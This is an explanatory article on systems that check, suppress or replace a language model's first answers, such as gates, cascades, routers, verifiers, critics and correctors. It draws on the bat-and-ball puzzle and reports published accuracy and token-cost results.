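# Learned vetoes over a language model's first answers

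## What it means to veto a model's first answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and a chatbot is a language model that continues a conversation. Developers can add a second stage, either a component or a trained behaviour, that evaluates the model's first answer and can withhold it, cut it short, withdraw it or replace it. Psychologists studied something similar in people decades earlier, and one of their puzzles shows the parts of the task.

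A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.00, only 90 cents more than the ball. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) included this puzzle in a three-question test. Respondents often crossed out 10 and wrote 5 next to it, never the reverse, which showed that they were suppressing the quick answer. Frederick thought that catching the error was nearly the same as solving the problem, since almost everyone who avoided "10 cents" answered "5 cents".

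Later experiments, which Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick published in 2023, weakened that claim. The blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) quotes them at length. In one comparison, 13% of people solved the puzzle unaided and 23% solved it after a warning that many people miss it. When the experimenters told people that 10 cents was not the answer, success rose by 16 to 23 percentage points, but many still failed. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) gives their names for the resulting groups: the "reflective" get it right at once, the "careless" switch to 5 cents when told that 10 cents is wrong, and the "hopeless" cannot or will not work out the right answer even then.

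Correcting a wrong first answer takes three steps: noticing that it may be wrong, withholding it, and finding a better one. The hint alerted everyone to the possible error, which was all the help careless people needed. Someone who read the hint and still wrote 10 failed to withhold the answer, and someone who replaced 10 with another wrong number failed to find a better one. People may also notice a problem without showing it. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* raises the question of whether people who answer 10 cents are aware that something is wrong, which would mean they noticed the problem but didn't withhold the answer.

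The same division applies to machines. The *first answer* is whatever the model produces before any second stage acts on it, whether that is a whole answer, part of a reply, or a proposed action. A *veto* is the second stage's decision not to release the first answer as it stands, and an *override* is a veto followed by a different answer. A *false veto* occurs when the second stage suppresses a good first answer, and a *missed veto* occurs when it releases one it should have suppressed.

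### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It passes the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with logit z has probability exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Suppose that after "The ball costs" the token "10" has a logit of 6 and the token "5" a logit of 4.5. The model is then exp(6 − 4.5), or about 4.5, times as likely to write "10" as "5". It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. Later tokens therefore depend on the ones already written, which ordinary generation cannot delete.

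Logits also show how close a choice was. In *When to Think Deeply*, He and Feng (2026) compute an average logit margin, which is the gap between the largest and second-largest logit at each step, averaged over the answer. In the example, that gap is 1.5. They also average the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. A trained controller takes both averages as inputs and releases or suppresses the quick answer. A wide margin does not prove that an answer is correct, as in the bat-and-ball puzzle, which is hard because the wrong answer comes easily.

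The model computes its logits from activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. A small classifier called a probe can use these numbers to estimate, for instance, whether the reply in progress is harmful.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers. Initial training sets them by making the network predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with approved answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, a scoring rule rates it, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. Developers use both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to build second stages.

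A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. For the puzzle, it might let the ball cost x and the bat x + 1.00, set their sum to 1.10, and find that x is 0.05. Without such steps, early models gave the intuitive wrong answer, much as people do. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) gives an example in which a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. GPT-3 priced the cooker at $160, but the right answer is $80. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that as the earlier models grew, the intuitive wrong answer replaced more random errors. According to the 2023 paper's full title, the bias had disappeared in GPT-4, so the puzzle now serves more as an illustration than as a test of current systems.

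A model's first answer is harder to identify when the model writes a chain of thought. Psychologists can make people give a first answer. In *Adieu Bias*, a study of reasoning training among French speakers, participants answered quickly under a strict time limit while remembering a pattern of dots, then answered again slowly without either constraint. Asking a language model to skip its reasoning is less reliable. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out its reasoning in 99.9% of its open-ended responses with thinking switched off. Strict answer-only instructions produced more bare answers across five models, but mean accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, so a first answer obtained this way is partly a product of the instruction.

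### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists call the suppression of unwanted or inappropriate actions response inhibition. The classic laboratory test is the stop-signal task of Gordon Logan and William Cowan, who published their model of it in 1984. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual form. A participant presses a key to match the direction of an arrow. On about a quarter of the trials, a stop signal follows the arrow after a varying delay, and the participant must not press. The standard account treats these trials as a race between a "go" process started by the arrow and a "stop" process started by the signal. Whichever finishes first determines whether the participant presses the key. A later signal is harder to obey because it gives the stop process less time. *A reaction-time adjusted PSI method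 for estimating performance in the stop-signal task* traces this result to Logan and Cowan. A classifier that monitors a reply as it appears on a screen similarly has limited time to stop it.

Two other strands of psychology inform the machine designs. Dual-process theory separates fast, automatic responses from slower, effortful reasoning. In *Slower is not always better*, correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem took longer than the intuitive wrong one, which fits this theory. Conflict-monitoring theory, which Matthew Botvinick and colleagues set out in 2001, proposes that conflict between possible responses triggers the extra effort by signaling a need for more control. The researchers He and Feng draw on all of this work but call the likeness "a computational analogy rather than a biological claim".

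That caution is warranted, partly because the human case is unsettled. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, notes that Meyer and Frederick doubt that the puzzle is a textbook example of two systems, partly because people often know how they arrived at 10 cents. The laboratory task is also easier in one respect, because the experimenter supplies the stop signal, whereas a second stage has to detect that something is wrong.

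Direct comparisons between people and models also give mixed results. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models text versions of the Stroop task, in which the right response is the colour of a word that may name a different colour. When word and colour disagreed, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The effect was smaller in the larger models. On a go/no-go task, where some prompts call for no response, none of the nine models with 27 billion or more parameters (weights) responded when it should not have, while people did so 21.4% of the time. Text versions omit the time pressure and movement that make these tasks hard for people, so a good score is weak evidence of human-like inhibition.

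### Where a veto can act

The simplest time to veto an answer is after the model has finished it, when the second stage can judge the whole answer before the user sees any of it. A *gate* only decides whether to release or suppress the answer, while a separate critic model can point out faults or write a replacement. Waiting for the full answer delays the response and may waste the computation used to generate it.

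During reasoning, a model may reach a candidate answer in its chain of thought and then reject it a few lines later. This requires no other program. But because the same network produces both the candidate and the objection, a flaw in the network can affect both.

Other designs act while the model is writing its reply. The model can learn to emit a special token that withdraws the text before it, which is called backtracking, or a separate classifier can monitor the reply and stop it partway. If the reply is streamed to the user, they will see part of the bad answer before a late veto takes effect.

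The deepest interventions act inside the network, changing its activations or lowering the logits of particular tokens. The unwanted answer may then never become text, so researchers must infer what it would have been from the network's internal numbers.

A separate second stage can still make the same mistake as the model it checks. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a system that explores several lines of reasoning and uses a small learned predictor to decide which to continue. On the bat-and-ball problem, the predictor may give a high score to the line that subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 because its wording is coherent. The system then follows that line and may never try the algebra. Meyer and Frederick suspect that people similarly accept any answer that is approximately right when they check their work. When they reduced the price difference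 between the bat and the ball, which moved the intuitive answer further from the correct one, solution rates rose from 14% to 57%.

Vetoing a first answer differs from training a model so that the bad answer is less likely in the first place. If a developer fine-tuned a model on thousands of price puzzles until "5" had the highest logit from the start, accuracy would improve without a veto, because there would be no wrong first answer to reject. The two-response method in *Adieu Bias* can separate these cases in people. Training that improves the fast response has changed the intuition, while training that improves only the slow response has taught correction. The cases can be harder to separate in models, because fine-tuning may both teach a model to backtrack and make the errors that would trigger backtracking rarer. A better final score does not show which of these changes caused the improvement.

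### What a veto gains and loses

Overriding an answer changes accuracy in only two ways. It can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one. Hence, over any fixed set of questions:

change in accuracy = (wrong first answers replaced by right ones − right first answers replaced by wrong ones) ÷ number of questions

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) states this formula for models that revise their own answers, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calls the equivalent expression an exact accounting identity. The formula follows from counting alone, so it holds for any kind of second stage.

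In a hypothetical example, a model's first answers to 100 questions include 80 correct ones. A second stage vetoes 25 of the 100 answers and sends those questions to another model for a fresh attempt.

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Released unchanged | 70 | 5 |
| Vetoed, new answer right | 3 | 6 |
| Vetoed, new answer wrong | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

The second stage detects errors well. It vetoes 15 of the 20 wrong answers, and 60% of its vetoes fall on wrong answers, although only 20% of all answers are wrong. Yet accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, because the replacements correct six wrong answers and spoil seven correct ones. *Corrective precision*, the share of vetoed cases in which the first answer was wrong and the replacement is right, is 6 out of 25, or 24%. The system is weaker at finding better answers than at detecting errors. Zhang likewise distinguishes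 spotting an error from predicting a useful revision in real systems, since a doubtful answer may stay wrong on a second attempt and a correct one may be spoiled.

If the second stage offered no replacements, 70 of the 75 released answers would be right, or 93%. That is well above 80%, but users would receive ten fewer correct answers. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

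Whether a second stage helps depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the second stage repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then (1 − p)c − ph, so the second stage helps only if c is greater than h × p/(1 − p). In the example, c is 30% and h is 8.75%. At p = 80%, the break-even value of c is 35%, so the system loses accuracy. If the model started at 50%, the same rates would raise accuracy by more than ten points. The multiplier p/(1 − p) grows with starting accuracy, so better models leave less room for false vetoes. Reitich notes that it climbs from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a second stage that spoils more than one right answer in 19 cannot break even, even if it repairs every error.

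Losses of this kind are easy to find in experiments. When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to 3,270 yes/no reading questions, Zhang counted 122 repaired answers and 159 spoiled ones, a net loss of 1.1 points. In an experiment by Reitich, Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. It repaired 32 answers and spoiled 114, which lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the two models switched roles, the other model repaired 263 answers and spoiled 10. The rates at which a model repairs and spoils answers are therefore not fixed properties of the model.

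Training can change both how often a model repairs wrong answers and how often it damages right ones. *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026), which presents a way to train self-correction, reports repairs on 6.4% of questions and damage on 1.7%, a net gain of 4.7 points. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training raised the rate at which a model fixed its wrong answers from 9.5% to 14.5% and cut harmful changes to right answers from 15.8% to 1.4%, so much of the benefit came from leaving right answers unchanged.

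Without the two counts, readers cannot determine any of this from accuracy before and after. Reitich works through a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the model could have repaired none and spoiled eight, repaired all nine and spoiled seventeen, or anything in between.

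## Gates that decide whether a finished answer is released

A gate's value depends on which answers it suppresses and what happens to those questions afterwards. He and Feng built a gate into IDPR (Inhibitory Deliberative Problem Reasoning), a system that combines two mathematical language models of about seven billion weights each. The fast model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes only a final answer, which takes about five tokens. The slow model, OpenR1-Distill-7B, writes a long chain of thought first. The system releases the fast answer unless the gate, which they call an inhibition controller, vetoes it, in which case the slow model answers the question instead.

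### How the controller decides

The controller takes as input the question, the fast answer and measurements from the fast model's run. These include the average log-probability, the average logit margin, the number of candidate answers and how long the model took. They also include whether a program can find a final answer in the output, and whether the text repeats itself or breaks off.

One small network encodes the text and another encodes the measurements. Their combined output feeds three prediction heads, which are separate output layers on a shared base. The first predicts how much the slow model would improve the answer, the second predicts how much its reasoning would cost, and the third predicts the chance that the fast answer is wrong and the slow one right. He and Feng define the quality gain that the first head learns to predict as

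ΔQ = α(A_slow − A_fast) − ρ(F_slow − F_fast)

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, F is a penalty for a malformed answer, and α and ρ set the relative importance of the two. With α at 1 and no format problems, ΔQ is +1 when slow reasoning repairs an error, −1 when it spoils a right answer, and 0 when the two models are both right or both wrong. The controller then computes a switch score:

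S = predicted ΔQ − λ × predicted cost

It vetoes the fast answer if S reaches a threshold τ. The weight λ sets how heavily cost counts against a veto. Only the slow model's cost is included, because the system has already generated the fast answer.

Suppose the controller predicts a 30% chance of a repair and a 10% chance of a spoiled answer, which gives a predicted gain of 0.20. If the predicted cost is 0.5 and λ is 0.1, the score is 0.15, and the controller vetoes the answer if the threshold is 0.15 or lower. An answer that is probably wrong can still score near zero if the slow model would probably get it wrong too.

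To train the controller, He and Feng ran both models on the same problems and checked their answers against the known solutions, which gave the true gain and cost for each problem without human labelling. The switch score doesn't use the third head, but training that head also trains the shared layers to recognise repairable errors. He and Feng gave these cases extra weight because they are rare. They then used 2,000 separate problems to choose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy within a limit on slow calls, and kept that threshold for the final test.

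### What 410 vetoes achieved

The test set contained 5,000 problems, half from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and half from a harder collection called Mixture-of-Thoughts. IDPR vetoed 8.20% of the fast answers, and accuracy rose from 47.90% to 48.92%. He and Feng compared IDPR with vetoing the same number of answers chosen at random, by lowest average log-probability, or by smallest average logit margin.

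The paper reports accuracy and corrective precision. The numbers of repaired and spoiled answers below are calculated from those figures with the accounting identity.

| Choice of 410 answers to veto | Accuracy | Corrective precision | Errors repaired (calculated) | Right answers spoiled (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.76% | 13.41% | 55 | 112 |
| Smallest logit margin | 47.84% | 11.46% | 47 | 50 |
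| Lowest log-probability | 48.22% | 21.22% | 87 | 71 |
| IDPR's controller | 48.92% | 27.07% | 111 | 60 |

The controller repaired twice as many errors as random choice and spoiled about half as many right answers. Its vetoes repaired 111 answers and spoiled 60. If the two outcomes were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The remaining 239 vetoes didn't affect accuracy, because the fast and slow answers were both right or both wrong.

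The net gain was 51 right answers, but average output rose from 5.26 to 519.42 tokens per problem. That added about 2.6 million tokens over the whole test, or roughly 50,000 for each net right answer. He and Feng also report a utility score that penalizes tokens and malformed answers. IDPR scored slightly lower on it (0.4731) than releasing every fast answer (0.4789).

The controller's advantage over choosing by log-probability came entirely from the harder half of the problems. On GSM8K, the controller vetoed 6.68% of answers and raised accuracy from 60.20% to 60.96%. Choosing by log-probability reached a slightly higher 61.04%, but used more vetoes and more tokens. On the harder problems, the controller vetoed 9.72% of answers and raised accuracy from 35.60% to 36.88%, while choosing by log-probability lowered it to 35.40%.

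He and Feng also tried a more cautious threshold, which vetoed only 2.10% of answers and reached 48.20% accuracy. Its corrective precision was almost unchanged at 27.62%. By calculation, it repaired 29 errors and spoiled 14 right answers, using about 46,000 tokens per net gain. Moving to the main threshold added 305 vetoes, which repaired 82 more errors and spoiled 46 more right answers. Precision barely fell as the number of vetoes quadrupled, so within this range a higher switch score was not a much better sign of a repairable error. The choice of threshold mainly affected how many errors were repaired and how many tokens that took.

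Two attempts to improve the system had little effect. Training the controller on randomly sampled fast answers, instead of the fast model's most likely answer, saved some tokens but gave 48.78%. Refining the fast model with reinforcement learning gave 48.74%.

The slow model probably limited the gain more than the controller did. The main results don't include a score for using the slow model on every problem, but the random vetoes give an estimate. On those 410 problems, slow reasoning corrected 55 wrong answers and replaced 112 correct answers with wrong ones, a loss of about 14 points. If that held for the whole test set, the slow model alone would score about 34%, give or take several points for sampling error, well below the fast model's 47.90%. Some of the slow model's answers may have been cut off or malformed. A stronger slow model would make fewer correct answers wrong, and might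 be good enough that a gate would only be useful for saving money.

The random vetoes also show how much a perfect gate could gain. If slow reasoning would repair 13.4% of all answers, the test contained about 670 repairable errors, and IDPR fixed 111 of them, or about one in six.

Another limit is that the test problems came from the same two sources as the training problems, and one of the controller's inputs was a label indicating the source, which a real user's question doesn't have. The controller could have used this label to learn that fast answers to Mixture-of-Thoughts problems are less reliable, and none of the reported variants removes it. He and Feng also argue that a gate should use the fast answer as well as the question, but they don't compare IDPR with a version that uses only the question. Both confidence-based rules also use measurements of the fast answer, so the results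 show that the controller uses this evidence better than a simple cut-off does, but not how much the evidence helps beyond the question alone.

### Deciding before or after an answer exists

The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes systems that choose between models before generation, based on the question, from those that choose after generation and can also use the response. RouteLLM chooses before generation. Its developers trained it on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot replies to estimate the chance that a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question. This saves the computation needed for a first answer but leaves no answer to veto.

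Routers that see only the question seem to reach a common limit. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best set-ups scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of them looked up the most similar training questions and chose the model that had done best on those. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7% on one benchmark when the researchers took a majority over ten answers from each model, which reduces the effect of lucky answers by weak models.

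Lu and colleagues attribute this to routers learning which models are good overall but struggling to predict which will succeed on a particular question. On a benchmark with nine models, questions that at most three models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap to the oracle. More training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points across eight routers. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of a model's attempt.

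Other comparisons found similar results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models, found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) puts the best routers a few points above the best single model and about twenty points below the oracle.

Routing has also caused trouble in practice. Users complained after OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT with GPT-5, and according to Fortune (2025), the company said it had fixed buggy routing. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and $5 subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED. The reports don't show how often the router chose badly.

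*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for waiting until an answer exists, in systems that retrieve passages before answering a question. Their answers depend on the passages as well as the question, so a router that receives both question and answer has more information than one that receives only the question. The paper also argues that suppressing every low-confidence answer cannot make full use of that information, because partial evidence can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. The argument is weaker when there is no retrieval and the model always picks its most likely token. The question then fully determines the answer, so receiving the answer helps only because a small router cannot compute what a much larger model would write.

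The established way of using the answer is a cascade, in which a cheap model goes first and the system calls a more expensive one only if the cheap model's answer seems inadequate. The best-known early example is FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes FrugalGPT as querying models in increasing order of cost until an answer gets a high enough score from a learned scorer. Because a cascade checks each answer before calling the next model, FrugalGPT doesn't fit among the systems that typically choose a model before seeing an answer, where He and Feng place it. IDPR is better understood as a two-model cascade whose gate predicts the benefit of a second attempt.

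Recent cascades gain more than IDPR did. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) chose cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

Bouchard also explains why predicting errors isn't enough. His analysis uses AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the cheap and expensive models. Let R₁ be the AUROC of the cheap model's confidence score for its own correctness, and R₂ the AUROC of the same score for the expensive model's correctness. Averaged over all possible rates of escalation, the accuracy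 gain over escalating at random is

p₁(1 − p₁)(R₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(R₂ − ½)

Suppose the cheap model is right 60% of the time and the expensive one 70%, and the score predicts the cheap model's errors well, with R₁ at 0.8. If it predicts the expensive model's errors poorly, with R₂ at 0.55, the gain is about 6 points. If R₂ is 0.75, because the score mostly reflects how hard the question is for any model, the gain falls to 2 points. In a simulation on competition mathematics problems, Bouchard kept R₁ at 0.9 while making the score depend more on difficulty the models shared. The advantage over random escalation fell from 3.9 points to −1.1.

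The same problem may explain why logit margin performed badly in He and Feng's test. Vetoing the answers with the smallest margins repaired fewer errors than vetoing answers at random. The slow model also wrote about 8,700 tokens for each of those small-margin problems, compared with about 6,300 for random ones, which suggests they were hard for both models.

One remedy is to train the gate to predict the gain from a second attempt, as He and Feng did. Bouchard tested this with scores computed from the text of the question and answer. On four of the five benchmarks, scores trained to predict the difference between the two models' correctness gave cascade gains 1.3 to 2.7 points larger than scores trained to predict only whether the first answer was right. On the fifth, there was almost no difference.

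A gate can also work without any training. *DART* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can either answer directly or think at length first. The model writes two quick drafts, and the system releases the answer if they agree. If they disagree, the model thinks, with a token budget that depends on how uncertain the drafts were. With the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, DART released 78% of answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems without thinking and scored 88.2%, against 85.6% when the model thought every time. On harder Olympiad problems it scored 69.8%, against 71.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the benefit is that DART uses fewer tokens. It cut thinking tokens by 67% on the first set and 45% on the second, but total tokens, including drafts and final answers, fell by only 35% and 9%.

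DART's larger gains on programming problems, up to 22.5 points, are less informative. On these problems, Lee and colleagues checked whether two drafts agreed by running both on the benchmark's reference tests, which a system in ordinary use would not have.

### Letting quick answers overrule slow reasoning

In both IDPR and DART, once the gate has suppressed the fast answer, the slow one replaces it even if it is worse. IDPR replaced about 60 right answers with wrong ones this way. YOTO, the method Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *You Only Think Once*, can abandon slow reasoning before it finishes and go back to quick answers for that question.

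They developed it for vision-language models, which read images as well as text, because long reasoning often failed on visual mathematics. On the MathVision benchmark, the 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 scored 44.2% when answering directly and 40.1% when thinking. The model finished 64.5% of its chains of thought within the limit of 32,768 tokens. Of those, 62.2% were correct, although they may have been for the easier problems. Raising the limit to 80,000 tokens let the model finish most of the others, but fewer than a quarter of these were correct.

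YOTO has up to three stages:

1. The model writes up to four direct answers. A probe reads its internal activations and measures of token confidence, and estimates the probability that each answer is right. YOTO adds up the probabilities for matching answers and releases an answer if its total reaches 2. Since every probability is below 1, this takes at least three matching answers.
2. If no answer reaches 2, the model starts one chain of thought. Every 1,024 tokens, a second probe, the failure head, estimates the chance that the reasoning will finish with the right answer. YOTO stops the reasoning if the estimate falls below 0.118. If the reasoning finishes, its answer receives one vote with a weight of 1, and the answer with the highest total wins.
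3. If YOTO stops the reasoning, or it ends without an answer, the model writes up to four more direct answers, whose probabilities join the earlier totals.

Direct answers can therefore prevail either by outscoring the chain of thought or because the reasoning is discarded. Suppose three direct answers give C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and a fourth gives D with 0.3. C's total is 1.6, which isn't enough to settle the question. If the chain of thought then concludes D, D's total rises to 1.3 and C still wins. If the failure head stops the reasoning, YOTO discards it without trying to extract an answer, and C also wins.

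Tan and colleagues left the language model's weights unchanged. They trained both probes by logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. For the 2-billion-weight model, the two probes together have only 6,155 adjustable numbers. They divided the MathVision problems into five groups and scored each group with probes trained on the other four.

YOTO raised accuracy over ordinary thinking from 14.0% to 30.7% in the 0.8-billion-weight model, from 40.1% to 57.3% in the 2-billion model, and from 68.3% to 73.7% in the 4-billion model. Much of this gain came from sampling several direct answers. A plain majority vote over eight of them scored 27.7%, 54.5% and 71.3%, which is 2.4 to 3.0 points below YOTO. Removing the failure head lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in the smallest model, 1.5 in the middle one and 0.3 in the largest. Replacing the answer probe's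 probabilities with equal votes lowered it more, by 3.1 to 4.8 points, but that version also generated about half as many tokens, so fewer samples may explain part of the loss.

Token confidence was a poor substitute for this probe. Weighting the eight votes by token confidence, measured in two ways, raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points over a plain majority. The researchers suggest that after a model misreads a diagram, the rest of its answer follows from the mistake, so the model assigns those tokens high probabilities.

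To measure how often the failure head stopped reasoning that would have succeeded, Tan and colleagues let every abandoned chain of thought run to its end. Of these chains, 9% to 12% would have reached the right answer. In the 2-billion-weight model, about 60% would never have finished and 30% would have finished with a wrong answer. The head stopped 88.8% of chains in the smallest model but 4.8% in the largest, where most reasoning finished anyway. Forcing an answer out of stopped reasoning worked less well than returning to direct answers, and scored 25.0% in the smallest model.

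Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.03 and 0.27 changed accuracy by no more than 0.8 points, because the failure head gave few chains a score in that range.

At its standard settings, YOTO used more than twice as many tokens as ordinary thinking in the two larger models. The 2-billion-weight model wrote an average of 54,000 tokens per problem, compared with 22,600. Writing several direct answers in parallel limited the delay, so the 4-billion-weight model took 182.5 seconds per problem with YOTO and 176.6 with ordinary thinking. Settings that used fewer tokens lost part of the gain, but the 2-billion-weight model still reached 53.0% within the token budget of ordinary thinking.

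YOTO's advantage depends on how a model fails. InternVL3.5, another family of vision-language models, is much better at thinking than at answering directly. Tan and colleagues trained new probes for its 2-billion-weight version, and YOTO scored 41.2% on MathVision, compared with 36.5% for ordinary thinking. With the 4-billion-weight version, YOTO scored 50.1% and thinking alone scored 49.9%.

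## Separate models that criticise or rewrite an answer

A gate suppresses a whole answer even when only one line is wrong. A second model that examines the answer in detail can instead score it (a verifier), write objections to it (a critic), or write a new version (a corrector).

| Second model | What it learns from | What happens to the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Answers marked right or wrong | The system releases it, suppresses it, or prefers one with a higher score |
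| Critic | Examples of good criticism, or rewards for criticism that leads to improvement | Nothing, until its author or another model revises it |
| Corrector | Pairs of worse and better answers | The corrector's version replaces it, although the two may be identical |

*CriticGen* (2026) describes a single model that scores an answer, diagnoses its weaknesses, suggests a change and rewrites the answer, using the same criteria for each step.

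### Verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems along with a verifier for them. A language model that makes a mistake early in a solution rarely recovers, so they had it write many solutions and trained a second model to choose one. The training had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems. They stopped after two passes, because further training made its solutions too similar to each other.
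2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem. Cobbe and colleagues marked a solution right if it reached the correct final answer.
3. They trained the verifier to predict these marks.

For each test problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system released the one with the highest score. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. The same kind of score could also control a gate.

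Because the marks depended only on the final answer, some solutions with faulty reasoning counted as right. Accuracy rose as the generator wrote more solutions, up to about 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

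A verifier of this kind produces a number without writing out any working. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained language models to write a step-by-step check first and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". Since any single check may contain a mistake, they averaged the score over K = 32 checks:

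score = (1/K) × the sum of p("Yes" | problem, solution, check) over the K checks

In one example, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20% discount. The solution treated $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A conventional verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the bundle's price itself and gave the solution 0.0015.

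Training such a verifier requires examples of good checks. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them for the mathematics problems. Selecting the checks that reached the right verdict wasn't enough, because a guess is right half the time. So they showed Gemini a correct solution to compare with the one it was checking, but left the correct solution out of the verifier's training examples.

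Using a nine-billion-weight verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to GSM8K problems raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. A verifier trained only on grade-school problems also raised the share solved in the much harder MATH collection, from 28% to 44.6%. But the method takes a lot of computation, since choosing among 32 solutions with 32 written checks each requires 1,024 checks per problem.

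Generative verifiers can also train other models. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends them beyond mathematics and code by having the verifier compare an answer with a reference answer, and uses the verifier's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. This method needs reference answers, which developers have during training but which are usually unavailable when a verifier monitors answers to users' questions.

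### Critics

A critic's purpose is to identify what should change in an answer, which a score doesn't do. The hard part of training a critic is deciding which criticisms to reward. A critic rewarded for how good its criticism looks may learn to give advice that the model that wrote the answer can't follow. If the reward depends only on the quality of the revised answer, the critic may be rewarded for improvements it didn't cause.

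*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a reward for the critic that depends on the whole exchange. An author model writes an answer, the critic comments on it, and the same author model revises it. The critic receives a reward only if it identified a real weakness, the author model followed the advice, and that aspect of the answer improved. For example, a critic that says an essay's second paragraph lacks evidence receives nothing if the paragraph already had enough, if the author model ignores the comment, or if the new evidence makes the paragraph worse.

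This reward discourages false vetoes, since a critic gets no reward for objecting to a good answer. Training alternates between the critic and the author, which is fine-tuned on successful revisions, because advice that suits a weak author may be too basic for a better one. A critic trained this closely with one author may be less useful to another.

### Correctors

A corrector doesn't depend on the author to carry out a revision. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained one without any human examples of corrections. A generator wrote several answers to each question, and a scoring rule gave each answer a value. Any two answers to the same question with different values then formed a training pair, with the worse answer as input and the better one as the target. The chance of choosing a pair for training was proportional to

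exp(α × improvement in value + β × similarity between the two answers)

A larger α favours big improvements, while a larger β favours small edits. The corrector's own attempts were added to the collection as training went on, which supplied new pairs.

For mathematics problems, the generator wrote short programs, each with a value of 1 if it produced the right answer and 0 otherwise. In one problem, Jennifer grooms two dogs for 20 minutes each per day, and the task is to find how many hours she spends grooming them in 30 days. The generator's program gave the total in minutes, and the corrector added a line dividing it by 60.

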